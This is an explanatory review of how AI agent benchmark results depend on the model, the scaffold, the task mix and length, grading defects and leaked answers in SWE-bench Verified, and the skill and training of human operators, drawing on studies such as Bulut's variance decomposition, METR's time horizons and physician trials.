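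The method works with log-odds. If the probability of success is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a 50% chance to 62%, but a 95% chance only to 97%, so the scale allows for the shrinking room at the top. Apart from a constant, which can be counted as part of the difficulty, Bulut's equation is:

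log-odds of success = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect − task difficulty

- The model effect is what a model contributes in every scaffold.
- The scaffold effect is what a scaffold contributes with every model.
- The pair effect is whatever remains for a particular submission once its model and scaffold effects have been added.
- Task difficulty is the same for every submission.

The first three terms add up to the submission's ability. If they are 1.2, 0.4 and −0.1, its ability is 1.5. The submission then has a 73% chance of success on a task of difficulty 0.5 (log-odds of 1.0) and a 27% chance on a task of difficulty 2.5 (log-odds of −1.0).

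Bulut assumes that each kind of effect follows a normal distribution and estimates its variance. The shares of the model, the scaffold and the pair are each one's variance divided by the sum of all three. The sum excludes task difficulty, so the shares describe differences in ability, not all the variation in results.

The pair effect includes the interaction between model and scaffold, or how well the two fit together, but also chance, data errors and any differences that the labels hide, such as a newer version or more attempts. Bulut dropped two submissions with faulty result files, one of which marked every task as unsolved although the submission had reported a score of 69.6%. Keeping them would have raised the variance of the pair effects from 0.29 to 1.67.

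The table gives Bulut's shares, with bootstrap intervals in brackets where the paper reports them. Bulut obtained the intervals by refitting the equation to 100 data sets simulated from the original fit.

| Data | Submissions | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one disclosed model | 109 | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, connected core | 35 | 81% (54–93%) | 14% (2–39%) | 5% (2–14%) |
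| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all | 143 | 88% (82–93%) | 8% (4–14%) | 4% (2–6%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, connected core | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

### The connected core of a leaderboard

The first row of the table is untrustworthy because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds run only one model. Suppose a model appears in only one scaffold, which runs no other model, and their submission's ability is 2 units above average. The results cannot show how much of the 2 units comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

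In such cases, the calculation still divides the 2 units in proportion to the overall variances. On the full data, this assigns about 1.06 to the model, 0.76 to the scaffold and 0.18 to the pair. This division only repeats the overall split, so it isn't evidence for it. Undisclosed models make the problem worse. Bulut had to treat each of the 34 submissions that didn't name a model as using a separate one, since nothing links their models to any others.

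Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the leaderboard's connected core, in which every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold runs at least two models. To find it, he removed every submission whose model or scaffold didn't meet this condition. Each removal can leave another model with a single scaffold, so he repeated the step until nothing changed. On SWE-bench Verified, this left 35 submissions, with 10 models and 10 scaffolds.

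The scaffold's share fell from 38% in the full data to 14% in the core, mainly because the core's models differ more in ability. The variance of the model effects is 5.11 in the core, compared with 1.66 in the full data, and this difference alone would have cut the scaffold's share to 18%. The scaffold effects also vary less in the core, with a variance of 0.85 compared with 1.19, which explains a smaller part of the drop. The drop doesn't prove that 38% was too high, because the two groups of submissions differ in these ways and the core's interval, 2% to 39%, includes 38%.

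Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides better data, because more than half of its models appear in several scaffolds and most submissions include five attempts at each task. Its shares hardly change between the full data and the core, and its intervals are much narrower. Among the models and scaffolds that teams submitted to this benchmark, the model accounts for most of the differences in ability.

### Whether the effects add up

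*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) had earlier used the same equation without the pair effect, treating an agent's ability as the sum of its model's ability and its scaffold's. Few agents appear on more than one leaderboard, but many models and scaffolds do, so estimating the two separately let the researchers put four coding benchmarks on one scale and predict results for untested combinations of model and scaffold.

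The predictions were tested on agents whose model and scaffold both appeared elsewhere in the data, but not together. They were scored by the chance that a randomly chosen success had received a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. On SWE-bench Verified, this was 0.930, compared with 0.852 for a baseline that used only each task's average success rate and 0.949 for a version that had already seen all the results.

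Good predictions of this kind are weak evidence for additivity. In a related test, Ge and colleagues replaced the sum of the two abilities with the larger one, and the measure fell only from 0.939 to 0.937. The measure depends mostly on telling easy tasks from hard ones, as Bulut also found, so it is barely affected by how model and scaffold abilities are combined.

Ge and colleagues have stronger evidence that a model's estimated ability carries over between scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, their estimates of model ability correlated at 0.974 with estimates from the Terminus 2 scaffold alone. However, the Terminus 2 results went into both sets of estimates, which tends to raise the correlation. Bulut estimated the model effects without any Terminus 2 results and still found a correlation of 0.95 over 25 models.

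Bulut tested additivity directly by fitting the equation with and without the pair effect. The version without it fitted far worse on both benchmarks, with a test statistic of 184.9 in the SWE-bench core and 181.2 in the Terminal-Bench core. A value of about 4 would normally be enough to reject additivity. Since the pair effect includes chance and version differences, the tests don't prove that all of the departure from additivity comes from interaction between model and scaffold.

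They are also a poor measure of the size of the departure. A SWE-bench submission covers 500 tasks, so Bulut could estimate its ability with a typical standard error of 0.14 units, which makes even modest pair effects easy to detect. The standard deviation of the pair effects was 0.56 in the SWE-bench core and 0.31 over all of Terminal-Bench. For a task that an average agent solves half of the time, a pair effect one standard deviation above average raises the chance of success to 64% in the SWE-bench core and 58% on Terminal-Bench. A model one standard deviation above average raises it to 91% and 82%, respectively.

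An additive model can give useful predictions even when additivity fails. To predict the score of a new model-scaffold pair, Bulut adds the model and scaffold effects and sets the unknown pair effect to zero. His predictions were off by an average of 7.4 points for 36 SWE-bench submissions whose model and scaffold he had seen only separately, and by 4.1 points for 102 Terminal-Bench submissions whose model and scaffold both appeared in other submissions. In simulated leaderboards, the error was about 5 points when the pair effects had a standard deviation of 0.3 and about 14 points when the standard deviation was 1.0.

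Most of that accuracy comes from knowing the model. If Bulut had ignored the scaffold and predicted each score from the average of the same model's other submissions, the errors would have been 7.2 and 4.9 points. The scaffold estimates did not reduce the error on SWE-bench and reduced it by less than a point on Terminal-Bench. An average error of 4 to 7 points is also too large to rank the leading systems, whose scores are often closer than that.

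Adding up scores in percentages works much worse. When Bulut predicted each score as the model's average plus the scaffold's average minus the overall average, the error on the 36 SWE-bench submissions rose to 13.7 points. One reason is that this method can count a model's strength twice, since a scaffold that has run only strong models has a high average because of them. If the model and the scaffold each average 70% and the overall average is 53%, the prediction is 87%.

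Modest pair effects also explain why scaffold orderings reverse more easily than model orderings. Given the variances from the SWE-bench core, switching models would reverse the order of two randomly chosen scaffolds about 24% of the time, while switching scaffolds would reverse the order of two randomly chosen models about 11% of the time, because models differ more than scaffolds do. Bulut found 2 such reversals in 15 comparisons of models, both with small gaps.

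The additive account is therefore adequate for roughly forecasting the score of a new model and scaffold combination, but unreliable for choosing a scaffold for a particular model. It may also become less accurate, since Ge and colleagues warn that model and scaffold effects may not stay independent as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

### Why ranges and variances give different impressions

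Liu and colleagues found that the range of scaffold effects was 78% as wide as the range of model effects, while Bulut attributes 14% of the variance to the scaffold and 81% to the model. These results differ partly because Bulut reports variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. A model variance six times the scaffold variance means a standard deviation only about 2.5 times as large.

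A range depends only on the two most extreme results, and it tends to grow with the number of things compared. Liu and colleagues compared ten scaffolds, whose effects had a range of 37.6 points, and seven models, whose effects had a range of 47.9. If both sets of effects came from normal distributions, these ranges would imply standard deviations of about 12 points for scaffolds and 18 for models. The scaffold would then account for roughly 32% of their combined variance and the model for 68%. The same fit can therefore support "comparable" if the effects are measured by range, or "mostly the model" if they are measured by variance.

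A single unusual scaffold can greatly widen the range of estimated abilities. Ge and colleagues estimated the abilities of 72 scaffolds, which ranged from 1.45 down to −2.95. The lowest was RAG, an early scaffold based on retrieving relevant files, and the next lowest was at −1.13. Without RAG, the range shrinks from 4.4 units to 2.6.

Studies consequently give very different ratios of scaffold to model effects. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports that on Claw-SWE-Bench, another coding test, scores varied by 27.4 points across scaffolds and 29.4 across models. But Liu and Han point out that one of those scaffolds scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so the scaffold range partly reflects how well each scaffold was connected. They also cite Agents' Last Exam, where five scaffolds spanned 4.9 points and twelve models spanned 16.8. *The Scaffold Effect in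 Coding Agents* calls its scaffold effect (0 to 8 points) and model effect (4 to 10 points) comparable, but it compared only two models, which were close in strength.

Both measures depend on which models are included. The abilities that Ge and colleagues estimated range from −5.01 for GPT-3.5 to 3.66 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and including old, weak models increases the model's share of the variance. For a buyer choosing among the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, the scaffold could easily matter more than the model, because their estimated abilities are within 0.33 units of one another. The size of the scaffold's effect is hard to judge from these estimates, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once.

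The same point may reconcile *How good is your harness?* with Bulut's finding that the model accounts for 88% of the variance in scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. That share describes the whole leaderboard, while the gain from picking the best model depends on which model the user would otherwise have used.

The division between model and scaffold also depends on which outcome is measured. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers several kinds of agent task and records costs. After adjusting for the benchmark and the price of the runs, they found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did. Adjusting for price removes some of the advantage of strong models that cost more to run. Most of the scaffolds were also used on only one benchmark, so a scaffold's estimated effect could include a benefit specific to that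 benchmark, while the analysis estimated a single effect for each model across all benchmarks. The result is about performance for a given price, so it doesn't contradict Bulut's figures for ability.

### Pairings that teams chose themselves

None of the leaderboard results is causal, because teams choose which model to put in which scaffold and tune the two together. A team with skilled engineers may build a good scaffold, get early access to a strong model and pay for extra attempts, but the leaderboard records only the final score. The connected core ensures that models and scaffolds overlap enough to estimate separate effects, but the overlapping submissions still come from teams with different skills and budgets. Bulut states this limit, as do Liu and colleagues.

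Dan and colleagues ran an experiment with three models in three scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro V2. The model accounted for 2.65% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the scaffold for 0.29%, and their interaction for 0.36%. Of the variance these three account for together, 80% is due to the model, 9% to the scaffold, and 11% to the interaction.

These figures describe successes and failures rather than log-odds, and they depend heavily on Inkling's poor results in the Pi scaffold. With only three models and three scaffolds, different choices could change the split a lot. Still, the model's share is close to the 81% in Bulut's SWE-bench core, and here team skill cannot explain it. All three shares are small compared with the task's, which was 31.7% of the variance, about twelve times the model's.

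## How results depend on the task

Large differences between tasks need not affect a comparison between agents, since some tasks may be hard for all of them. The choice of tasks matters more when it changes which agent performs best.

### Difficulty, kind and advantage

A task's difficulty is how hard it is for every agent. Its kind is a feature it shares with other tasks, such as being a code repair or needing web research. An agent-by-task advantage is how much better an agent does on a task than the agent's general ability and the task's difficulty would predict. The success rates below are invented.

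| | Fix a bug in a small program | Fix a bug in a large program | Compare five products online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 50% | 35% |
| Agent B | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Average | 75% | 45% | 45% |

The bug in the large program is harder for both agents. Their success rates are each 30 points lower than for the small program, so A keeps its 10-point lead. The product comparison is as hard as the large program when the two agents' success rates are averaged, but B leads by 20 points. If the tasks differed only in difficulty, A would score 50% on the product comparison and B would score 40%. A actually scores 15 points lower than that, and B scores 15 points higher.

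Making tasks harder for every agent can shrink a lead, for example when both agents fail nearly every run, but it cannot reverse one. A lead can reverse when some tasks favour a particular agent, so a ranking depends on the mix of tasks. If a fraction *w* of a test consists of tasks like the product comparison and the rest resemble the large bug, A scores 50 − 15*w* per cent and B scores 40 + 15*w* per cent, so B leads once *w* exceeds one third.

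Agent B's advantage on one task, comparing five products, would have to recur on other web research tasks to show that B is better at web research in general. B may have done better on this task because its model had read about those five products in training.

### Rankings that reverse between kinds of task

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested how the kind and length of a task affect results. They built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by estimated human working time into four groups: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and more than 2 hours. Each combination of kind and length has 33 tasks. Ten models with downloadable weights attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs. The results here are from the simpler scaffold, ReAct. The table shows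 how often five of the models fully solved tasks from the two groups with the longest tasks.

| Model | Software engineering | Document processing | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 77.3% | 90.9% | 50.0% |
| Mistral 24B | 69.7% | 64.6% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 21.2% | 60.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.1% | 53.5% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 11.6% | 40.9% | 27.3% |

GLM-4.5 Air leads Llama 3.3 70B by 65 points on software engineering and trails it by 18 on web research. Mistral 24B and Qwen3 32B also change places between the two. Each rate is based on 66 tasks, so the margin of error on a gap between two models is about 17 points if repeated runs of a task always give the same result, and smaller otherwise. Both web research gaps are slightly larger than 17 points, and the software engineering gaps are far larger.

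These kinds of task differ in their environments and grading as well as in the skills they need. In software engineering, the agents worked on local files and a test suite checked their code. In web research, they searched the live web, which changes over time, and the grader checked for expected names and for quantities within a range. GLM-4.5 Air's low score on web research could reflect poor searching or answers in a form that the grader did not recognize. Khanal and colleagues suspect the unpredictability of live search.

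### Length and compounding errors

Averaged over the ten models, the success rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1% on the three groups of longer tasks. Some models' rates fell much more than others'. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B solved similar shares of the shortest tasks (74.7% and 75.8%), but on the longest tasks Llama solved 54.5% and Qwen3 solved 34.3%. This 20-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since each of these rates has a margin of error of about 9 points. Another table in the paper gives slightly different rates, with a gap of 19 points.

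The usual explanation for such declines is that errors compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability *r*, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *r*ⁿ. Agents that get 99% and 98% of steps right complete a 5-step task in 95.1% and 90.4% of runs, a gap of about 5 points. They complete a 50-step task in 60.5% and 36.4% of runs, a gap of about 24 points.

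However, compounding alone cannot explain the gap between Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B. Two agents that do equally well on short tasks should be about equally reliable at each step, and so should also do equally well on long tasks. Compounding also cannot explain why Llama 3.3 70B did better on the longest tasks than on those of 30 minutes to 2 hours, of which it solved only 37.4%. The kind of task explains more. Llama 3.3 70B's advantage on long tasks came mostly from web research. On the two longest groups together, it led Qwen3 30B by 40.9 points on web research, 12.6 on document processing and 0.5 on software engineering.

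Some models also declined faster than the formula predicts. Khanal and colleagues assumed that tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours take about four times as many steps as the shortest ones. Qwen3 30B should then have solved 0.758⁴, or 33%, of them, but it solved 22%. The researchers attribute the shortfall to errors that lead to further errors. This explanation requires that agents can normally recover from a mistake. If a single wrong step ruined a task, clustered errors would leave more runs free of errors and so raise the success rate. Another possible explanation is that the steps in longer tasks are harder. The cap of 120,000 input tokens per run could also contribute, since long tasks are more likely to reach it.

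*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) controlled the number of steps directly, using synthetic tasks and mostly older models. In one task, the agent follows a hidden chain of records, each of which reveals where to look next. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in every run with 2 or 4 steps, but in only 67% of runs with 8 steps and 27% with 16. Across all the tasks, *r*ⁿ, which assumes the same reliability *r* at each of *n* steps, described the decline better than two other formulas in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In long runs, however, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and agents rarely recovered from an error. Mittal also shortened the history that the agents kept without changing the number of steps. Success then fell even faster as steps were added, so the growing amount of text was probably not the main cause of the decline.

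The time a person takes to do a task is an imperfect guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while Khanal and colleagues estimate 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same length. This may explain why scores fell much more with task length for software tasks than for document tasks. Average partial credit, which counts completed subtasks, fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document tasks.

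### Time horizons in different domains

METR's time horizon turns the relationship between length and success into a measure of ability. METR fits this curve to an agent's results:

log-odds of success = *β* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *β* is 0.6, roughly the average on METR's software tasks, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its horizon, a 35% chance for one twice as long, and a 23% chance for one four times as long.

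METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives time-horizon estimates from nine existing benchmarks. The best models of the time had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, contest mathematics and programming. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter. The computer-use estimates are rough, because METR had only overall scores for some benchmarks and had to assume a value for *β*.

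In some domains, length hardly predicts difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than 2 minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. On a test made from freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to the price of the job. METR advises against using video length or price to measure a model's ability.

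Even for software, a tenfold increase in task length adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Tasks of similar length also differ in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

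The estimated speed of progress depends on the choice of tasks too. When METR (2026) updated its task set, the estimated doubling time of time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Errors in the human working times affect this trend less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

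Very long tasks are the hardest to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that METR has few such tasks and often has to guess how long they take people. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR published its latest update in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. METR's staff rated none of the AI evaluations designed by models as clearly useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical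 arguments.

Results from inside AI companies suggest a similar difference between benchmarks and ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80%-success horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Differences in how the companies and METR measure horizons could explain part of these gaps.

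### AI help with four workplace tasks

The task can also change how much AI helps a person. AISI's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot experiment with 500 participants and four tasks, each representing an activity common to many occupations. AISI randomly chose which participants could use a large language model from early 2025. The model served as an assistant, not an autonomous agent. The table shows the statistically significant differences between participants with and without AI.

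| Activity | Quality | Time taken | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | +22% | not significant | not significant |
| Drafting technical specifications | +23% | not significant | not significant |
| Organising and planning work | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Interpreting information for others | not significant | −42% | +102% |

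AI therefore seemed to improve quality on monitoring and drafting, speed on interpreting information, and neither on planning. But there may be a real effect even where the result was not significant. Points per minute is quality divided by time, and AISI estimated the changes on a logarithmic scale, so the ratios for points per minute and time can be multiplied to give the change in quality. If all three estimates for interpreting information use the same responses, they imply that quality rose by about 17% (2.02 × 0.58 = 1.17), which is not far below the improvements in monitoring and drafting. AISI describes the uncertainty around all its estimates as high and calls the results preliminary, since splitting 500 people across four tasks and two groups left small samples.

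AISI suggests that AI helped less with planning because the task was open-ended. The grading may also have contributed. AI graders scored the answers, and they agreed less with human graders on planning (0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on the other tasks (0.82 to 0.92). Noisier scores make a real effect harder to detect. Each activity had only one task, so the experiment cannot show whether AI helps less with planning in general or only with this planning task.

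### Selection, grading and leaked answers

Benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, which limits the kinds of work that benchmarks cover. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that software can check. In other research, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it assessed their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

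SWE-bench Verified shows how task selection and grading can make results misleading. Its tasks are problems that the developers of 12 projects had already fixed. The agent gets the problem report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its change solves the problem without breaking anything else. To build the set, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept 500.

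OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found serious defects in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other correct ones. For example, one task's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a working solution without that function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description. One such description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three.

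The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The 362 tasks outside the audit could have other defects, such as tests that accept wrong answers. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, and runs only the 484 of the 500 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure.

A task that rejects every correct answer looks like a very difficult one. If 16% of tasks did this, agents that would otherwise score 90% and 80% would score about 76% and 67%, and their ranking would stay the same. Leaked answers can change the ranking, because a model that was trained on the original fix may meet requirements that appear only in the hidden tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description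 did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Recall of this kind can be mistaken for better coding. The 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by about that much in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, using up to 15 turns to draw out memorized details. Each model reproduced the original fix or specific details of the task description for some tasks. This is strong evidence that their training data included some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but that benchmark also turned out to have many broken tasks.

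### Different skills under one label

Even after removing defective and leaked tasks, evaluators have to decide which tasks belong together. METR's comparison of domains groups two benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena, as computer use. OSWorld shows the agent an image of the screen and requires it to click in the right place, while WebArena gives it the structure of a web page as text. In March 2025, the best agents' time horizons on both benchmarks were about 50 times shorter than in other domains, so computer use was difficult for agents in either form.

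Poor results on OSWorld and WebArena may have different causes. OSWorld attributes 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, but METR notes that these might not explain the poor results on WebArena. A model that learned to click accurately could improve greatly on OSWorld without improving on WebArena. A label that covers both benchmarks may therefore help predict difficulty but not which agent will do better. Splitting the label into clicking and page reading would help, but clicking tasks also differ from one another, and the splitting could continue until each category contained a single task. It is more practical to test whether an agent's advantage on some tasks with the label predicts its advantage on the others.

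To justify a claim about a whole kind of task, researchers need to define in advance which tasks belong to it and sample many of them, including ones that call for different skills. They should also give the same agents other kinds of tasks with similar lengths and grading, so that neither can explain a difference in results. That difference should appear on most of the sampled tasks and on new ones that were not used to form the claim. Repeating one task many times cannot replace this variety. The 66 long web research tasks used by Khanal and colleagues are better evidence about a kind of task than AISI's single planning task. But one team designed all 66 and graded them in a similar way, so another team's web research tasks could rank the same models differently.

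## How operators and their training change results

Most agent benchmarks run without a human operator, but in ordinary use a person decides what to delegate, writes the instructions, and accepts or rejects the result. Two people can therefore get different results from the same system on the same task, and these benchmarks don't measure how large that difference is.

Much of the research on operators used chat assistants, which give answers and leave the user to act on them. An agent does more of the work before anyone checks it, so findings about chat may not apply to agents.

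### What operators bring and what they do

Operators differ in at least four ways. Subject knowledge is what they know about the subject of the task, such as medicine or a particular program. General ability is how well they solve problems without help. Experience is practice with the tool, and formal training is teaching meant to improve how they use it. These don't always go together. For example, a senior doctor may never have used a chatbot, and someone who uses one every day may not have learned to check its answers.

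Operators first influence results by choosing what to delegate. In a study described in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), Kumar and colleagues watched 19 developers work on 33 software issues with Cursor's coding agent. Some developers handed over a whole issue in one message, while others split it into smaller tasks. Operators also give the agent instructions, and subject knowledge can help them do this even when the agent writes all the code. *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports that the main obstacle for developers using Cursor was the agent's lack of project-specific knowledge, and that supplying it improved success.

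After the agent produces something, the operator has to notice any errors, which usually takes subject knowledge, and decide whether to accept the work. That decision also depends on how much the operator trusts the agent. Experience or training can teach people where a system tends to fail, but a long run of good answers can lead them to stop checking.

An operator who checks an agent's work can improve or worsen the results, depending on how accurate the agent is. Suppose an agent gets 60% of tasks right, and its operator corrects half of its errors but spoils a tenth of its correct work. Together they succeed on 74% of tasks (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5). If the operator corrects and spoils work at the same rates with an agent that gets 95% of tasks right, success falls to 88%. At these rates, checking improves the results of any agent that is right less than about 83% of the time and worsens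 those of a more accurate one.

### Ability alone and ability with AI

People who solve problems well alone may not be the best at solving them with AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) estimated the two abilities separately for 667 people, using a public dataset of answers to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with help from a randomly assigned chat model, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are old by current standards.

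The method is item response theory, which Bulut also used to separate models from scaffolds. Here it has two equations:

- Working alone: log-odds of a correct answer = ability alone − difficulty alone
- Working with AI: log-odds of a correct answer = ability with AI − difficulty with AI

Each person has two abilities and each question has two difficulties. The same questions appear in both conditions, so the calculation can adjust for some people getting easier questions.

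Three answers reveal little about one person. Someone who gets 55% of such questions right will get all three right about 17% of the time and all three wrong about 9% of the time. Riedl and Weidmann therefore fitted the equations to everyone at once, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, and drew conclusions only about the group. The equations predicted unseen answers clearly better with two abilities per person than with one.

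The correlation between people's ability working alone and their ability working with AI was 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.54. If both abilities are normally distributed, the better of two randomly chosen people working alone would also be the better one with AI about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the abilities were unrelated. Among people who had answered six questions alone, which gives a more precise measure of solo ability, the correlation was 0.64, and the chance rises to 72%. The two abilities are probably more closely related than a correlation of 0.34 would imply, but they are still different.

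AI also narrowed the differences between people. The variance of ability was 1.39 for people working alone and 0.58 for people working with AI. Part of this is a ceiling effect, since people who already get most questions right have little room to improve.

The choice of model mattered less when a person worked with the model. Alone, GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right and Llama 39%, while people alone averaged 55.5%. When people worked with the models, the gap between the two models shrank from 32 points to about 6. Testing the models alone would therefore greatly overstate the difference these users would see.

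It is less clear what makes someone good at working with AI. Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate each user's messages for signs of thinking about what information the AI had or needed. Users with higher ratings did better with AI, but not clearly better alone. However, the ratings come from the same messages the AI answered, so a clear message could get both a high rating and a good answer even if its writer hadn't thought about what information the AI had or needed. Riedl and Weidmann accept that they cannot show cause and effect.

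In a second dataset, 1,621 people saw an AI recommendation with an explanation but could not ask questions. They did better than people working alone only on questions the AI got right, and did worse on every question it got wrong. People who saw the recommendation varied almost as much in how readily they followed the AI as in their own judgement. Someone who usually follows advice will look skilled with an accurate AI and unskilled with an inaccurate one, so a measure of ability with one AI may not apply to another.

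This is limited evidence about people who operate agents. A multiple-choice question contains all the information needed, so the user doesn't have to decide what to delegate or supply missing background. The user also sees every answer and makes the final choice, whereas an agent may change dozens of files before its operator reviews any of them. Each person used only one model, so the data cannot show whether some people work better with particular models. Riedl and Weidmann list software development among the settings that still need testing.

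### Coding skill with an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small browser game with one of two tools, both running GPT-4.1. One was Aider, an agent that edits the user's files. The other was a chatbot that gave only short, generic pieces of code, so the students had to write the program themselves. Before starting, the students took a 12-question quiz on web programming.

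Students who had done better on the quiz built more accurate games with the chatbot, but quiz scores did not predict accuracy with the agent, and beginners' games were as accurate as experts'. That may be because the task was easy for the agent. The task description listed every requirement, and students at all levels scored highly, so there was little room for skill to make a difference.

Skill mattered more for how well students understood their own code. Those with higher quiz scores answered more questions about it correctly, whichever tool they had used. Agent users' understanding was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower than that of chatbot users. Among agent users, those who pasted in their prompts or accepted edits automatically tended to understand the least. Operators need understanding to notice an agent's errors, so subject knowledge could matter again on tasks where the agent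 makes more of them, though this experiment did not test that.

### Two trials with physicians

Two medical trials of chat assistants appear to show that people need training before AI helps them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians without special training gained almost nothing from GPT-4. In a later trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained physicians gained a great deal from GPT-4o. Each trial randomly gave half of its physicians access to the model alongside their usual resources, such as search engines and medical references. The physicians worked through descriptions of patients, and experts scored both their reasoning and their diagnoses.

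| | Goh and colleagues | Qazi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 50 in the United States | 58 in Pakistan |
| Dates | November to December 2023 | December 2024 to May 2025 |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Training in AI | None | 20 hours for everyone |
| Time for up to six cases | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score with the model | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Score without it | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
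| Adjusted difference (95% interval) | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) |

In the first trial, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, so the physicians with access to it were not getting all the help it could give. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompting might have helped, because they had refined their own prompt before testing the model alone. GPT-4 therefore had some skilled human help in reaching 92%. In the second trial, physicians learned to use AI and to recognise its mistakes, and those with access to the model did far better than those without. LUMS, Qazi's university, concludes that access is not enough and that training is essential.

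The second trial cannot support that conclusion, because physicians in both groups had the training. The 27.5 points are the effect of access to GPT-4o among trained physicians. Untrained physicians in Pakistan might have gained just as much, or much less.

Comparing the two trials doesn't solve this, since they also differ in country, participants, model, date and time allowed. Physicians with AI scored about the same in both trials, with the trained ones slightly lower, but physicians without AI scored 74% in the first trial and 43% in the second. If the scores are comparable, another possible explanation for the second trial's larger gain is that its participants had much more room to improve.

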